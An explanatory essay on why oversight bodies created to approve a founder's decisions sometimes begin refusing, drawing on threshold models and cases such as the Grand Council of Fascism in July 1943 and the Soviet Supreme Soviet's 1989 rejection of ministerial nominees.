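# How oversight bodies created to defer gain independent power

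## What a deferential body is and why founders create one

An oversight body is a group with a formal right to approve, reject or review someone else's decisions, such as a legislature, party council, constitutional court or company board. Rulers, governments and companies often set one up expecting its members to agree with whatever comes before them. The members often do, sometimes for decades, but some bodies later begin to refuse. The Supreme Soviet, the legislature of the Soviet Union, voted unanimously for most of its history. In 1989 its deputies refused for the first time to confirm several of the government's nominees for minister. Political scientists have studied such changes mostly in dictatorships and one-party states. Whether an oversight body will keep deferring is now also a question for the boards, trusts and review panels that AI companies have set up to oversee their own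 work.

### The terms

A *founder* is the person, party, government or company that creates an oversight body and expects its approval. Some founders inherit an existing body instead of creating one. The African presidents in Opalo's *Legislative Development in Africa* (2019), for example, took over legislatures that colonial governments had built, and decided whether to keep them and on what terms.

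A *deferential body* has a formal right to approve or review decisions, and members whom the founder expects to agree. China's National People's Congress is the best-known current example. At its March 2026 session, deputies approved the government's work report by 2,759 to 1, with 2 abstentions, according to Changhao (2026), who writes a newsletter about the congress. The most votes against any item was 44, on the report of the Supreme People's Court. In Vietnam a month later, all 481 deputies who voted approved the prime minister's list of ministers (Phạm, 2026, *Mr. Pham Duc An appointed as Governor of the State Bank of Vietnam*).

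*Formal power* is what the written rules allow a body to do. *Independence in practice* is a body's ability to decide against the founder's known wish and have the decision hold. The two often differ. *Contested or established?* (2019) compared legal rules with country experts' judgements for legislatures between 1900 and 2017. Where the law let a legislature dismiss the executive, the experts thought an attempt was likely to succeed in only about 60% of cases, compared with about 86% where the law let the executive dissolve the legislature.

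Formal power takes several forms, and two of the terms below describe the rules around a vote:

- *Confirmation power* is the right to accept or reject people nominated for office. The Vietnamese deputies have it, and in April 2026 they rejected nobody.
- A *veto* is the ability to stop a decision from taking effect. Kenya's president needed parliament's votes to amend the constitution, so its members could block any amendment.
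- The *power of delay* is the ability to postpone a decision because it is not valid until the body has acted. If a decree needs a council's opinion first, the councillors can hold it up by not giving one.
- The *default rule* says what happens if the body does nothing: the decision goes ahead, or it waits. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, give the example of England after 1688, where Parliament voted budgets for one year and the old budget did not carry over. The Crown could not finance the government by waiting.
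- *Agenda control* is the ability to choose what a body votes on, when, and in what form. In Kenya and Zambia the attorney general's office monopolised the drafting of bills, and bills that the president disliked often died there.

A *countermeasure* is a step a founder takes to undo a body's independence, such as dissolving it, replacing its members, changing its rules or cutting its funds. *Contested or established?* describes one in Venezuela, where the opposition in the National Assembly moved in 2016 to remove President Nicolás Maduro. He shut the assembly down and called for a constitutional overhaul that would let him bypass it permanently.

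### Why founders create such bodies

Gandhi (2009) found that rulers across all non-democratic states from 1946 to 2002 used legislatures and parties to neutralise threats and win cooperation from society. This contradicts an old view that legislatures under dictators are shams. Meng (2020), in *Constraining Dictatorship*, reports that authoritarian regimes had a legislature 85% of the time between 1946 and 2008. That frequency alone is weak evidence that legislatures serve these purposes, since one reason to have a legislature is simply that other states have one. Opalo argues that by the end of the colonial era, governments across the world accepted the division into legislature, executive and courts as the proper form of a state. New states that wanted recognition at home and abroad adopted it whether or not local politics could support a legislature.

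Rulers also want information, because people who fear a ruler are slow to bring bad news. Egorov and Sonin (2024) say that dictators use elections they do not intend to lose for purposes that include gathering information, disciplining officials and projecting strength. According to *What good is a fake legislature?*, from the political science site Good Authority, a ruling party can use parliamentary elections to learn how popular its local politicians are.

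A ruler can also give seats, which bring a salary, status and some say over policy, to people who might otherwise make trouble. Meng and colleagues recount how the Muslim Brotherhood in Jordan moved its opposition from the streets into the legislature once King Hussein offered it some influence over educational and religious policy.

The last and most demanding reason is to make a promise more believable to allies or investors. A founder may promise them a share of the government's income or protection from seizure, and a body that can object makes the promise look firmer. The evidence on investors is incomplete. In Good Authority's *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?*, Courtenay Conrad calls the link between authoritarian legislatures and economic growth robust but the mechanism unsettled, and rules out better protection of property as the explanation.

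In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) model a ruler who is too weak to govern alone, recruits allies and promises each a share *b* of the benefits. No higher authority can enforce the promise, so the allies' only remedy is to rebel. An ally who stays loyal gets *b* if the rebellion fails and nothing if it succeeds. An ally who joins gets the challenger's offer, θ, minus a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds when more than a fraction ρ* of the allies join, and each ally privately observes θ with a small error.

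An ally who is exactly undecided has no idea how many others will join, and so puts the chance of failure at ρ*. Staying loyal is then worth ρ*b and rebelling is worth θ − ρ*r. The two are equal when the challenger's offer, θ, is ρ*(b + r), and any better offer makes the ally rebel. If half the allies must join and b and r both equal 1, the challenger has to offer more than 1. Cheating is deterred because it cuts b to zero, and the challenger then only has to offer more than one half.

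Allies cannot see the ruler's accounts, so in a bad year, when there is nothing to share, they cannot tell an honest ruler from a thieving one. Regular meetings under known rules, in a council or a legislature, let them tell the difference, so they do not revolt over an honest shortfall. This fails if the ruler is too strong to fear a revolt, and Boix and Svolik expect such a ruler to abandon the institution. Their data on when legislatures exist fit the prediction, though they had to use stand-ins for the balance of power, such as how concentrated a country's exports were. Hecht (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival*, still sees only limited empirical support for the wider claim that legislatures stabilise autocracies by making rulers' promises to share credible.

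### The promise needs some power behind it

The weakness of any such promise, according to Meng, is that a leader who can create an institution can also dismantle it. Under Guinea's first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, the assembly met twice a year, and its only formal function was to endorse the president's laws and budget requests. No ally could have relied on it for protection. When Touré died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the assembly. Meng argues that an institution constrains a ruler only when it gives other people real power, as when a president appoints a defence minister who can then build a following.

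Meng and colleagues describe a founder caught between two bad outcomes. They call the first a Catch-22: if the founder can easily undo the body, nobody believes the promise. If undoing it is hard, people believe the promise, but the members now hold power they can use for their own ends, and a small concession may lead to larger ones. They take an example from a model by Fearon and Francois, in which elites who are giving up office write a constitution that protects them and back it with the threat of a coup. The longer they are out of office, the less influence they have in the army, until the threat is no longer credible and the new majority can rewrite the constitution. Elites who foresee this may refuse the deal at the start.

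An oversight body that could never hold power can still provide legitimacy, seats and salaries, but it cannot make a founder's promise believable. A founder who wants that has to accept some risk that the body will gain independent power.

Scholars disagree about whether weak or strong founders take the risk of sharing power. Meng argues that weak rulers do, because they need allies to survive and strong rulers do not. Opalo argues the reverse for legislatures, because a president who can watch and balance his rivals can more safely let a legislature meet and argue. Their reviews of each other's books in Democracy and Autocracy's *Constraining Presidents* (2021) show that they disagree partly because they define strength differently. Meng measures it at the start of the regime, by how likely other elites are to overthrow the ruler. Opalo measures the ruler's ability to monitor those elites,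 which can rise and fall. They also studied different bodies. A president can sack a disloyal minister, while a legislature gives dozens of elected people a means of acting together.

Both may well be right about their own cases. Opalo's confident founder is more likely to be surprised, because a ruler who concedes power under pressure usually knows what he is giving away.

### How founders secure deference

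Founders have five ways to keep an oversight body from using its power to refuse them. They choose its members, keep the ability to remove them, control its agenda, control its money and information, and punish dissent.

Founders can secure much of a body's deference by choosing its members, before any vote takes place. In Zambia, the ruling party strictly controlled who could enter the legislature. Founders can also pick people with no following of their own. Meng found that leaders often do this by choosing a vice president from an ethnic or religious minority, as Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, did with Daniel arap Moi.

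The threat of removal keeps sitting members careful. The presidents Opalo describes could call fresh elections or change the membership of the party that decided who could stand. Touré replaced his defence ministers so often that they averaged under three years in the post.

Agenda control includes control of time. Rory Truex, a political scientist who studies China's congress, said in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Two Sessions, Many Implications* that the congress puts 3,000 people in a room for eight days to get through about 100 decisions. At roughly a dozen decisions a day, delegates have no time for debate, even if they want it.

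Control over money limits both the body and its individual members. A legislature with few staff and few sitting days cannot examine much, and Opalo uses both as measures of legislative strength. Individual legislators in post-colonial Africa also needed the president's patronage to give voters what they expected. Like the ruler's allies in Boix and Svolik, members who see only the information the founder shows them cannot tell misfortune from cheating.

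Punishment is the *r* in that model, and it can be severe. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo for three decades, purged other elites at will. Some legislators have immunity from prosecution for their views, which limits how a founder can punish them.

### A test for independence

An oversight body shows independence in practice only when the founder's wish is known beforehand, the members decide against it, and the decision holds, so a vote against a proposal is not enough by itself.

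Kenya's parliament clearly passes the test. On August 14, 2001, President Moi came to parliament to vote in person for a constitutional amendment creating an anticorruption authority. Donors had made it a condition for releasing about $300 million. Moi's position was unmistakable, and members still defeated the amendment by 15 votes. Venezuela's assembly opposed President Maduro just as openly in 2016, but it fails the test because his countermeasure worked.

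Dissent that the founder arranged or welcomed is harder to judge. *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* cites Schuler's study of Vietnam, where deputies may openly debate certain delegated issues to hold government officials to account. A deputy who attacks a minister there may be brave and may even change the policy, but the attack serves the leadership's purpose, so it is not evidence of independence. Distinguishing this kind of dissent from defiance of the founder takes evidence from outside the chamber, such as what the founder said or lobbied for before the vote and whether the dissenters suffered for it afterwards. It also matters whose wishes were defeated. The same work cites research by Noble, Truex and others showing that rival parts of a regime often fight over policy inside these bodies. When one ministry defeats another, the founder has not lost unless the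 people in charge of both had backed the losing ministry.

The opposite difficulty arises when a body never refuses because the founder changes proposals beforehand. Noble, writing on Russia, and Lü and colleagues, writing on China, describe legislators who shape major decisions through dealings with officials, even though the outcome of the final vote is hardly in doubt. A sensible founder avoids defeats, so a powerless body and a feared one can both have a perfect record of approval. Such a body passes the test if there is evidence of an earlier version that the founder wanted but gave up because members would not accept it. The earlier version shows what the founder wanted, and its absence from the final law shows that the refusal held. Without that evidence, unanimous votes cannot show whether the body has independent power.

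Legislatures with similar voting records can differ in how much freedom their members have. Opalo distinguishes ends independence, the ability to reach any outcome a majority supports, from means independence, in which the president fixes the outcome but members can bargain among themselves over how to get there. Few African legislatures had ends independence after colonial rule, but some had means independence. Their members still could not choose the outcome, but they had a reason to build up staff, procedures and sitting time. Kenya's legislature had means independence, unlike Zambia's, yet for years the two voted alike. Under single-party rule, Zambia's parliament passed 91% of the government's bills, and Kenya's passed 89% under Moi. In the decade after multiparty politics arrived in the early 1990s, Zambia's parliament still passed 90%, while Kenya's passed 57% even though the president's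 party held a majority of the seats.

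## Why members who always agreed begin to refuse

A member who has approved everything for years may sincerely agree with the founder, or may disagree but think it too dangerous to refuse. A member who disagrees can start refusing without changing their mind, once refusal becomes less dangerous or other members seem likely to join in.

### One member's choice

Suppose a refusal succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, the member gains *b*, which might be a better policy, the approval of voters or a clear conscience. If it fails, the member pays a penalty *c*, such as the loss of a seat, a salary or their freedom. Agreeing brings neither. The member refuses when

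p·b > (1 − p)·c

which is the same as p > c/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 4, the member needs a chance of success above 0.8. A secret ballot might cut c to 0.5, because the founder can no longer tell who refused, and then any chance above one third is enough. The member's opinion of the proposal is the same in both cases.

The gain b must be something the member gets only by refusing. Someone who will benefit from the better policy however they vote may prefer to let colleagues take the risk. This temptation is weaker in a council of twenty or thirty than in a crowd, because a single vote is more likely to decide the outcome, but it does not disappear.

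### How one refusal leads to others

The chance of success depends mostly on what the other members do, and each of them faces the same problem. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled such situations by giving each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes and voting too.

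A member's threshold is the number of others who must refuse before that member does. If the thresholds in a council of ten run from 0 to 9, the member with threshold 0 refuses first, followed by the member with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have refused. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, only the first member refuses, because everyone else is waiting for at least two refusals. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but a newspaper would now report a lone troublemaker instead of a revolt. Granovetter, who used a crowd of 100, concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

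The result also holds when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the curve is narrow, hardly anyone acts, and as it widens the number rises gradually to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, though the average threshold has not changed. He then drew crowds of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In about half of these crowds, at most one person acts, because the draw leaves out the people who would have gone first or second. Two councils picked from the same party could differ just as much, as could one council before and after a single member retires.

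Real people do not act at an exact threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person in a simulated group a small probability of acting too early or too late. This made outcomes easier to predict, contrary to their expectation. Someone usually acted early enough to keep the cascade going across a gap in the thresholds, so the result depended more on how much the group wanted to act and less on its exact membership. A cascade could start in a group with nobody at threshold 0. The effect grew with the size of the group, so the outcome in a council of ten probably still depends heavily on who its members are.

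### Hidden preferences

Granovetter took thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, a theory of why revolutions surprise people, Kuran (1989) explains where thresholds might come from. He separates a person's *private preference*, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the *public preference* they express in front of others. In his theory, people gain from siding with the larger camp, which can reward its supporters, and suffer from saying what they do not believe. He leaves out any benefit from the revolution itself because one person can hardly affect whether it happens.

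In the simplest version of Kuran's model, each member has a private preference *x*, from 0 for full support of the founder to 1 for full support of the opposition, and expects a share *S* of the body to refuse. Rewards grow in proportion to the size of each camp and honesty counts equally, so refusing is worth S + x and agreeing is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The member refuses when S + x is more than 1. Someone at 0.7 therefore refuses once they expect more than 30% of the body to refuse. If the founder adds an extra reward of 0.4 for loyalty, that threshold rises to 50%.

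Long unanimity is weak evidence about what members want. Ten members who would each refuse as soon as one colleague did can approve everything for decades because nobody goes first. Sincere agreement produces the same record, and it is often the true explanation, since founders choose members who agree with them. The founder has no easy way to tell from the votes which it is, and members don't know what their colleagues would do either.

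Kuran's historical cases show how badly well-informed people can misjudge a regime's stability. The CIA studied Iran in September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, and judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive it. After a regime falls, people admit grievances they used to hide, and historians can then assemble an explanation that makes the fall look inevitable.

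A weakness of Kuran's theory is that it can explain almost any reversal once it has happened. Nobody can measure hidden preferences beforehand, and afterwards people have good reasons to claim they were always opposed. Only the theory's general pattern can be tested. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a computer simulation of the theory, reproduced rare but sweeping cascades, and their likelihood depended on how much people knew about the rest of the population. Neither the theory nor the simulation can predict which body will revolt next.

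### What changes the calculation

Four kinds of change make refusal more likely, and an observer can see all of them without knowing what members think.

**A failing founder.** A founder who may soon lose power is less able to punish, so c falls. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had faced protests before, but in 1989 they surprisingly did not respond with force, though China's government had done so a few months earlier. Agreement also becomes risky, because whoever takes over may punish those who stayed loyal. If a member expects to lose *d* by staying loyal, the condition for refusing becomes p·b − (1 − p)·c > −d. With b = 1, c = 4 and d = 1, the necessary chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

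**Secret voting.** If nobody can see how a member voted, neither camp can reward or punish that vote, and in Kuran's model the member has only honesty to consider. The member at 0.7 then refuses even if everyone else agrees, so no cascade is needed. A founder can still punish the whole body, for example by dissolving it, which is why c fell only to 0.5 in the example above. Secrecy also disadvantages cautious members, because they cannot see others refuse before they decide.

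Members can find out how others will vote by canvassing each other or signing a motion beforehand. With each signature, the next person can see that the motion is more likely to succeed, and once a majority has signed, they no longer have to guess. Canvassing is easiest in a small body. OpenAI's board, for example, needed only four directors to remove its chief executive in 2023. But canvassing is also dangerous, because anyone approached could report it to the founder.

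Members risk less by refusing when someone other than the founder decides whether they keep their seats. Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured teachers would, because their jobs were less secure. Kenya's parliament became much less compliant after multiparty elections arrived, and many of the Soviet deputies who rejected ministers in 1989 had won contested elections.

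### The Grand Council of Fascism, July 1943

Italy's Grand Council of Fascism is a hard test for this account, because its members voted openly against a dictator who had appointed many of them. Benito Mussolini created the council in January 1923, a few months after he became prime minister. D'Alfonso recounts in *Un'ambiguità istituzionale* that a short newspaper notice announced the council the day before it first met, in Mussolini's hotel apartment. The notice gave the head of government the right to convene and direct the meetings, but did not state the council's purpose or how it would reach decisions.

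A law of December 1928 made the council an organ of the state. In a chapter of Conti and Santini's *25 Luglio 1943* (2025), Silvia Filippi points out that only one of the law's 15 articles expressly let the council decide anything, and that article covered the list of candidates for parliament, the party's rules and policies, and the choice of party officials. On other matters the council gave advice, which the government had to seek on constitutional questions, including the powers of the king and of the head of government. The council could not dismiss Mussolini, because only the king had that power.

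Mussolini had nearly every means of securing deference. He presided over the council, called its meetings, set the agenda and could interrupt a session at any time. In October 1925, when party secretary Roberto Farinacci tried to oppose a resolution because nobody had voted on it, Mussolini telegraphed that the council was not a little parliament and had never voted on anything. He ended meetings by summing up the discussion in a resolution, which the members approved by saluting him. He did not consult the council on entering the Second World War. By July 1943 it had not met for more than three and a half years, as Soverina notes in *25 luglio 1943 crollo di un regime guerrafondaio e liberticida*.

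By July 1943 Mussolini was plainly failing. Allied troops landed in Sicily on July 10 and met little resistance in places. On July 19 Allied aircraft bombed Rome while he was in northern Italy, listening to Hitler criticise the Italian army. Several party leaders had already pressed him to call the Fascist Grand Council, and he had agreed.

Dino Grandi, a former foreign minister who presided over the lower chamber of parliament, prepared a motion. He and an ally, Luigi Federzoni, estimated that of 27 members, 4 would support it, 7 would oppose it and 16 were undecided. Over the next few days Grandi approached the others, including some he expected to oppose him. The party secretary, Carlo Scorza, showed the text to Mussolini, so this was not a secret conspiracy. According to sergiolepri.it's *Mussolini 26-27 luglio 1943*, Mussolini had known the text for three days before the vote.

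Grandi's motion called for the restoration of "all state functions" and invited the head of government to ask the king to take command of the armed forces. It did not mention removing Mussolini. Grandi had kept it vague on purpose, since few members would have signed an open call to end the regime. ANPI, the association of Italy's wartime partisans, believes that some of those present did not fully understand what they were voting for. Vague wording helps to recruit undecided members, because they can claim to have meant very little if challenged later. It also means that the vote overstates how many members had decided to bring Mussolini down.

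The council met at five in the afternoon on July 24, with armed Fascist militiamen in the courtyard and on the stairs. Grandi came armed too, with a pistol according to FIRSTonline and hand grenades according to other accounts. Shortly before midnight, Mussolini suggested adjourning until the next day. Grandi objected and demanded a vote, and he collected signatures during a short break. Mussolini warned the members that they would be in serious trouble if the king continued to support him. He then told Scorza to put Grandi's motion to a vote, without summing up as he usually did.

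Scorza called the roll and voted no himself. Emilio De Bono, an elderly marshal who had helped lead Mussolini's march on Rome in 1922, voted yes, and undecided members followed him. The motion passed with 19 votes, but sources differ slightly on the rest. Università di Padova's page on the motion gives 7 against and 1 abstention, but names eight opponents. FIRSTonline also lists eight, although its text gives 7 against, 1 abstention and 1 member who did not take part, which may explain the discrepancy.

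The ballot was not secret, so members could be punished for how they voted. After German troops freed Mussolini in September 1943, he headed a new government in the north, which put all 19 members who had voted against him on trial in Verona. It had captured only six of them, and the court sentenced the other 13 to death in their absence. A firing squad shot five of the six on January 11, 1944, including De Bono and Mussolini's son-in-law, Galeazzo Ciano. The sixth, Tullio Cianetti, had withdrawn his vote the day after the meeting and received thirty years in prison.

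With a penalty that large, the inequality implies that a member should refuse only if success is almost certain or loyalty looks nearly as dangerous. The military collapse made loyalty dangerous, and the signatures made success look more likely. The shift from 4 expected supporters to 19 actual ones is consistent with a cascade, but sixteen undecided men could also have reached the same conclusion separately after seeing Rome bombed.

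New patrons explain much less. Grandi did have one in the king, who had given him the monarchy's highest honour in March 1943, formally making him a royal cousin. Ciano and Giuseppe Bottai, another leading supporter of the motion, had lost their ministries in February and so had less to lose. But FIRSTonline's list of votes shows that six of the eight serving ministers and undersecretaries on the council also backed the motion, and they all owed their posts to Mussolini.

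Mussolini may have wanted to lose. Conti, one of the editors of *25 Luglio 1943*, suspects that Mussolini and Grandi planned the vote together so that a new government could make peace and save something of Fascism. This would explain why Mussolini let Grandi speak without interruption, allowed a vote and arrested nobody. If so, the council was still deferring to him. Conti admits that he has no direct proof, and there are no official minutes to check. Mussolini's warnings during the meeting count against the idea, as does his attempt the next day to persuade the king that the vote had no legal force. It seems more likely that he was tired and overestimated his hold on the members and the king.

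### The king's part

Mussolini went to see the king, Victor Emmanuel III, on the afternoon of July 25. The king told him that Marshal Pietro Badoglio would replace him, and military police arrested him as he left.

Many historians doubt that the council mattered much to this outcome. Sergiolepri.it's *Il colpo di stato del 25 luglio 1943* describes the vote as completing a plan that the king and the army had prepared long before, and as giving the king a constitutional pretext for dismissing Mussolini. Conti likewise calls the fall of Fascism a monarchical coup. There is good evidence for this view. On July 15, before Grandi reached Rome with his motion, the king had told Badoglio that he would be the next head of government. The army's chief of staff had spent months placing officers loyal to the king in important posts. And the council could not dismiss Mussolini, so the king could have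 treated its motion as only advice.

But the king had been hesitating for months. Politicians and generals had urged him to act since the spring, and Ferrari Zumbini recounts that he told them all he was a constitutional king. Only Grandi understood this as a request for a formal vote. Blitz Quotidiano, citing the historian Gianfranco Bianchi, reports that the king told Grandi he needed an unequivocal sign from some organ of the state, even though parliament could not function. He got that sign in the early hours of July 25. At seven that morning, the king's household minister spoke to him and then telephoned the chief of staff to say that the moment had come.

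The king might have acted without the vote, as the choice of Badoglio suggests, but probably later and with less cover. The pretext was therefore useful to him, and the council was the body best placed to supply it. Its members did decide against Mussolini's wishes, but their decision held because the king had soldiers and chose to use them. The objection also doesn't explain why the members voted yes when most of them did not know what the king intended.

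The council itself gained nothing. On July 27, at its first meeting, Badoglio's cabinet abolished it.

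## Rejecting nominees: the Soviet Union and China

The Grand Council's members challenged the founder himself, and five of them died for it. Members of a deferential body can also start much smaller, by rejecting one of the founder's nominees for office. Soviet legislators did this in the summer of 1989, and delegates to China's local legislatures did it thousands of times after 1995. The Soviet deputies went on to defy their leaders on larger matters, while China's ruling party seems to have benefited from the rejections.

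### Why nominees often come first

Refusing a nominee is easier than refusing a law. Members vote yes or no, so they do not have to draft and agree on an alternative. They can question the nominee in person, as the European Parliament does with nominees to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a bad answer gives them all the same reason for doubt. They can call a nominee unqualified without criticising the founder or his policies, which makes punishment less likely. The founder can propose someone else within days without giving up any policy, so he has less reason to fight. The lower penalty c and the higher chance of success p make the condition p > c/(b + c) easier to meet. Members who face a long list can also refuse a few names, approve the rest and still look loyal.

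Timing can matter as much as any of this. In May 1989 a Soviet economic weekly explained that all the ministers were about to resign and that the new Supreme Soviet would form the next government (translated by JPRS, a US government service, 1989). Its deputies therefore had to deal with nominees early, even if they would have preferred to start with something else.

Dissent does not always begin with nominees. In October 1988, a few deputies of the old Supreme Soviet voted against new laws that liberals saw as a threat to civil liberties. Veteran Soviet journalists could recall no other votes against a bill since the 1920s. But only 31 of about 1,350 deputies opposed one of the laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost Spreads to Soviet Parliament as Lawmakers Cast Unheard-Of Vote*. The laws passed, and the first refusals that succeeded were of nominees.

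Members may also reject a nominee for reasons other than fitness. In 1994 Russia's new lower house, the State Duma, rejected Tatyana Paramonova, President Boris Yeltsin's choice to run the central bank, by 127 votes to 107 in a secret ballot. Most factions and the Duma's budget and finance committee had given her preliminary approval. The Moscow Times' *Parliament Rejects Yeltsin's Bank Chief* reports that legislators described the vote as revenge for Yeltsin's dismissal of her predecessor.

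### The Supreme Soviet in June 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a livelier legislature. The old Supreme Soviet met for two six-day sessions a year, and the new one was to sit for two periods of three to four months. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Soviet Challenges Party Dominance*, he hoped it would help him get round officials who opposed his reforms and win popular support.

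Gorbachev still designed the new legislature to favour approval. According to Country Studies, a reference series, constitutional amendments in December 1988 set up a Congress of People's Deputies with 2,250 members. These members elected 542 of their number to the Supreme Soviet. Gorbachev reserved a third of the Congress's seats for the Communist Party and other public organisations. About 85% of the deputies elected the following spring belonged to the Party, though most candidates had faced real competition for the first time.

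Moscow's liberals believed in contested elections, so in the second stage they put forward 55 people for the city's 29 seats in the Supreme Soviet. The Los Angeles Times' *Liberals Rejected for Supreme Soviet* recounts that the whole Congress voted on them, and its conservative majority used the choice to defeat many of the most outspoken reformers. The weekly Moscow News counted 370 government or Party officials among the Supreme Soviet's 542 members.

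The new body's first confirmation fight came on June 7. Gorbachev nominated Gennady Kolbin, a regional Party leader, to head the commission that audited the government, but many deputies wanted the populist Boris Yeltsin. Half a dozen asked for a secret ballot with both names on it. Gorbachev answered, "Under the constitution, you can accept or reject my choice." He was denying them a choice of candidates while acknowledging that they could reject his. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Rebuffs Effort to Name Yeltsin to Key Post* reports that he counted 34 votes against Kolbin and 53 abstentions, and presumed that everyone else was in favour. Observers in the press balcony thought that about half the members had not voted.

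The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, then sent his list of ministers to the Supreme Soviet's committees for hearings. Kiernan, who studied the committees' first month of work, describes the hearings as an important symbol of the deputies' right to monitor the government and as the start of that monitoring. The committees declined to endorse six nominees, among them the sitting culture minister, Vasily Zakharov, and Vladimir Gribov, Ryzhkov's choice to run the central bank.

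Ryzhkov had promised to fight for his nominees to the end. The committees' role was only auxiliary, so he could have tried to win over the full house, but he gave way about a week later. "They simply did not meet demands in one area or another," he said, according to Time. Calling the nominees unqualified let the deputies refuse them without attacking the government and let Ryzhkov withdraw their names without admitting a political defeat.

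### The two votes on Kamentsev

Vladimir Kamentsev had directed Soviet foreign trade policy as a deputy premier for nearly three years, and Ryzhkov wanted to keep him. The full Supreme Soviet voted on him on Friday, June 30. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Legislature, in First, Rejects Kremlin Appointee*, he won 246 votes from the 419 deputies present, or 59%, but he needed 272, a majority of all 542 members.

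Under such a rule, an absent member hurts the nominee as much as one who votes no. If a body has N members and A attend, the nominee needs the support of more than N/(2A) of those present. With full attendance that is 50%, but with 419 present it was about 65%. Kamentsev lost on June 30 even though most of the deputies present supported him, so this first vote is poor evidence of defiance.

Three weeks earlier Gorbachev had done the opposite, counting silence as support for Kolbin. If half the members really did not vote that day, Kolbin would have fallen far short of 272 recorded votes. One nominee passed and the other failed largely because of how the chair counted members who had expressed no view.

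On Monday, July 3, the rule changed so that a nominee needed only a majority of those present, or 210 out of 419. The official news agency, TASS, explained that the old requirement was left over from the previous Supreme Soviet, which met for a few days a year and usually voted unanimously. The argument is reasonable, because in a legislature that sits for months some members are always away. But Ryzhkov immediately used the new rule to resubmit a man who had just failed under the old one.

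The deputies debated Kamentsev again on Tuesday. Freundschaft (1989), a German-language newspaper in Soviet Kazakhstan, reported that one deputy supported him on behalf of two committees and the budget commission. But Anatoly Sobchak, a deputy from Leningrad, called the country's foreign trade performance disastrous. Critics accused Kamentsev of nepotism, of importing too little foreign medicine and of speaking no foreign languages. This time he received 200 votes, ten fewer than he needed.

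Kamentsev lost because his support fell by 46 votes over a weekend. The 246 votes he received on Friday would have confirmed him under the new rule with 36 to spare. This second refusal clearly passes the test for independence because the government had shown how much it wanted him, a majority declined to support him, and Ryzhkov said he would propose someone else, though he still thought Kamentsev could do the job.

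The rule change probably provoked some deputies, who could see that the government had made the vote easier to win because it had lost, but there are other explanations. Friday's count had shown everyone that 173 of the deputies present did not support Kamentsev, so waverers who had thought they were nearly alone could now join them, much as in Granovetter's model. Sobchak's speech may have persuaded others. Attendance may also have changed. The Los Angeles Times gives 419 for both days, which would be an unlikely coincidence, and Freundschaft says that about a third of the deputies were missing on June 30, which would leave only about 360.

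Asking members to vote again does not always backfire. In December 1990 Gorbachev nominated Gennady Yanayev as vice president, and Yanayev fell 31 votes short of a majority of all members of the larger Congress, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Congress Approves Gorbachev Nominee*. Gorbachev asked for another ballot. He told the deputies that he wanted someone beside him whom he could fully trust, and they approved Yanayev, the Los Angeles Times' *After Rebuff, Gorbachev's Nominee Is OKd* reports. Gorbachev had appealed to them personally and kept the same voting threshold. Two cases cannot show whether the appeal or the unchanged threshold mattered more, but a founder who wants an easier voting rule would be wise to introduce it before a defeat, or at least save it for the next nominee.

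### How many nominees the deputies refused

Press counts of the rejections that summer range from four to about a dozen. They differ because reporters wrote on different dates and only some counted nominees who withdrew before a vote. The mid-July figure comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *New Parliament Surprisingly Feisty*. The figure of seven comes from a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Playing by New Rules*, and the highest comes from the same newspaper's review of the whole session, *Revitalized Soviet Parliament*.

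| Point in the session | Nominees refused | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| After the first hearings (Time) | 6 of 69 | Nominees whom committees turned down |
| After the first hearings (Los Angeles Times) | 7 of about 70 | The same six, plus one who asked to withdraw |
| July 4 (Los Angeles Times) | 10 of 57 | Nine who were dropped or stepped down, plus Kamentsev |
| Mid-July (The Christian Science Monitor) | 4 | One deputy premier and three ministers, apparently only those who lost a formal vote |
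| End of the session (Los Angeles Times) | About 12 | All of Ryzhkov's failed nominees for ministerial posts |

The Los Angeles Times' early report *Soviet Premier Rebuffed on Cabinet* said the first six refusals covered nearly half of a 13-member cabinet, but the Council of Ministers had about 70 members, so the 13 may have been only the first batch of nominees. The best estimate for the session is about a dozen refusals for some 70 posts, or roughly one in six. Kamentsev was the first to lose a formal vote in the full house. None of these figures seems to include Sergei Gusev, the deputy head of the Supreme Court, because his post was judicial. Deputies rejected him in early July by 162 votes to 127, with 73 abstentions, because he had held office before Gorbachev's reforms.

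### Whether Gorbachev had lost

Ryzhkov lost these votes, and Gorbachev may not have minded much. The Christian Science Monitor suggested that Gorbachev hoped the deputies would absorb criticism otherwise directed at him. Removing a few weak ministers could even have helped his reforms. He spoke up for Kolbin and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the deputies confirmed both. They also confirmed Vladimir Kryuchkov as head of the KGB, the security service, after lengthy questioning that he called the hardest examination of his life.

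In June, the Los Angeles Times editorial reasonably expected the Supreme Soviet to take its advisory role seriously without constantly opposing the government. The deputies soon went further. Before the session ended, and against the government's wishes, they narrowed a law on political dissent. In October they voted by 254 to 85, with 36 abstentions, to abolish the seats reserved for the Party and other organisations. NZPA-Reuter's *Supreme Soviet snub* described the vote as a rebuff to the Kremlin. Gorbachev had meant those seats to help secure a friendly majority, so the deputies were now attacking one of his means of control.

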